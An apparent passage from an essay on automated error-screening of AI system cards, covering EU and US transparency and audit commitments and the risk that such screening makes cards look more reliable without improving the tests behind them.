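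Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, controlling its quality and integrity, and protecting it from unintended changes. An error screen could help them meet part of this commitment. But the commitment covers documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and a public system card is a separate document.

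The code's safety chapter also requires a report to the EU's AI Office on the most serious risks and, with exceptions, evaluations by independent outsiders. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers are subject either way to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request documents and fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

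The newest promise in the United States is a voluntary one to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before the standards exist. Hiring auditors does not guarantee that they will examine system cards or see raw test results.

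### Tidier cards and truer cards

Routine screening could make cards look more reliable without improving the tests behind them. It could even hide an error. In the invented Heron 2 card, the summary correctly gave 71.2% and the table wrongly gave 72.1%. A hurried employee might resolve the flag by copying the table's number into the summary, which would remove the contradiction but leave the card wrong in both places. Staff should correct a number from the record of the test run, never from another page of the card.

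A screen can compare only what the card contains, so a developer could also reduce the number of flags by publishing fewer numbers or describing results more vaguely. A low number of flags would therefore be a poor target for staff.

Careless errors matter too. The mislabelled honesty plots in the Mythos Preview card showed readers the opposite of what Anthropic's text described. Correcting such a caption makes the card more accurate as well as tidier, and checking a card takes a few hours, which is little compared with the months of testing behind it.

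*Into the Unknown* itself contains errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues report results for nine agents and 135 papers, but they name only seven agents when describing the experiment and later refer to 105 papers, which is seven times 15. They also describe GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent to pass the integrity check on any paper, although their results list three. They probably added two agents late and didn't update some of the older text. A screen could have found these errors without the code or logs. Correcting them would spare readers some confusion but wouldn't change the main finding.

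Whether screening gives readers false confidence depends partly on how developers describe it. "We checked this card for errors" could suggest that someone had verified the results. A much more accurate description would be "We compared the numbers and statements within this card, but did not check them against the test runs."
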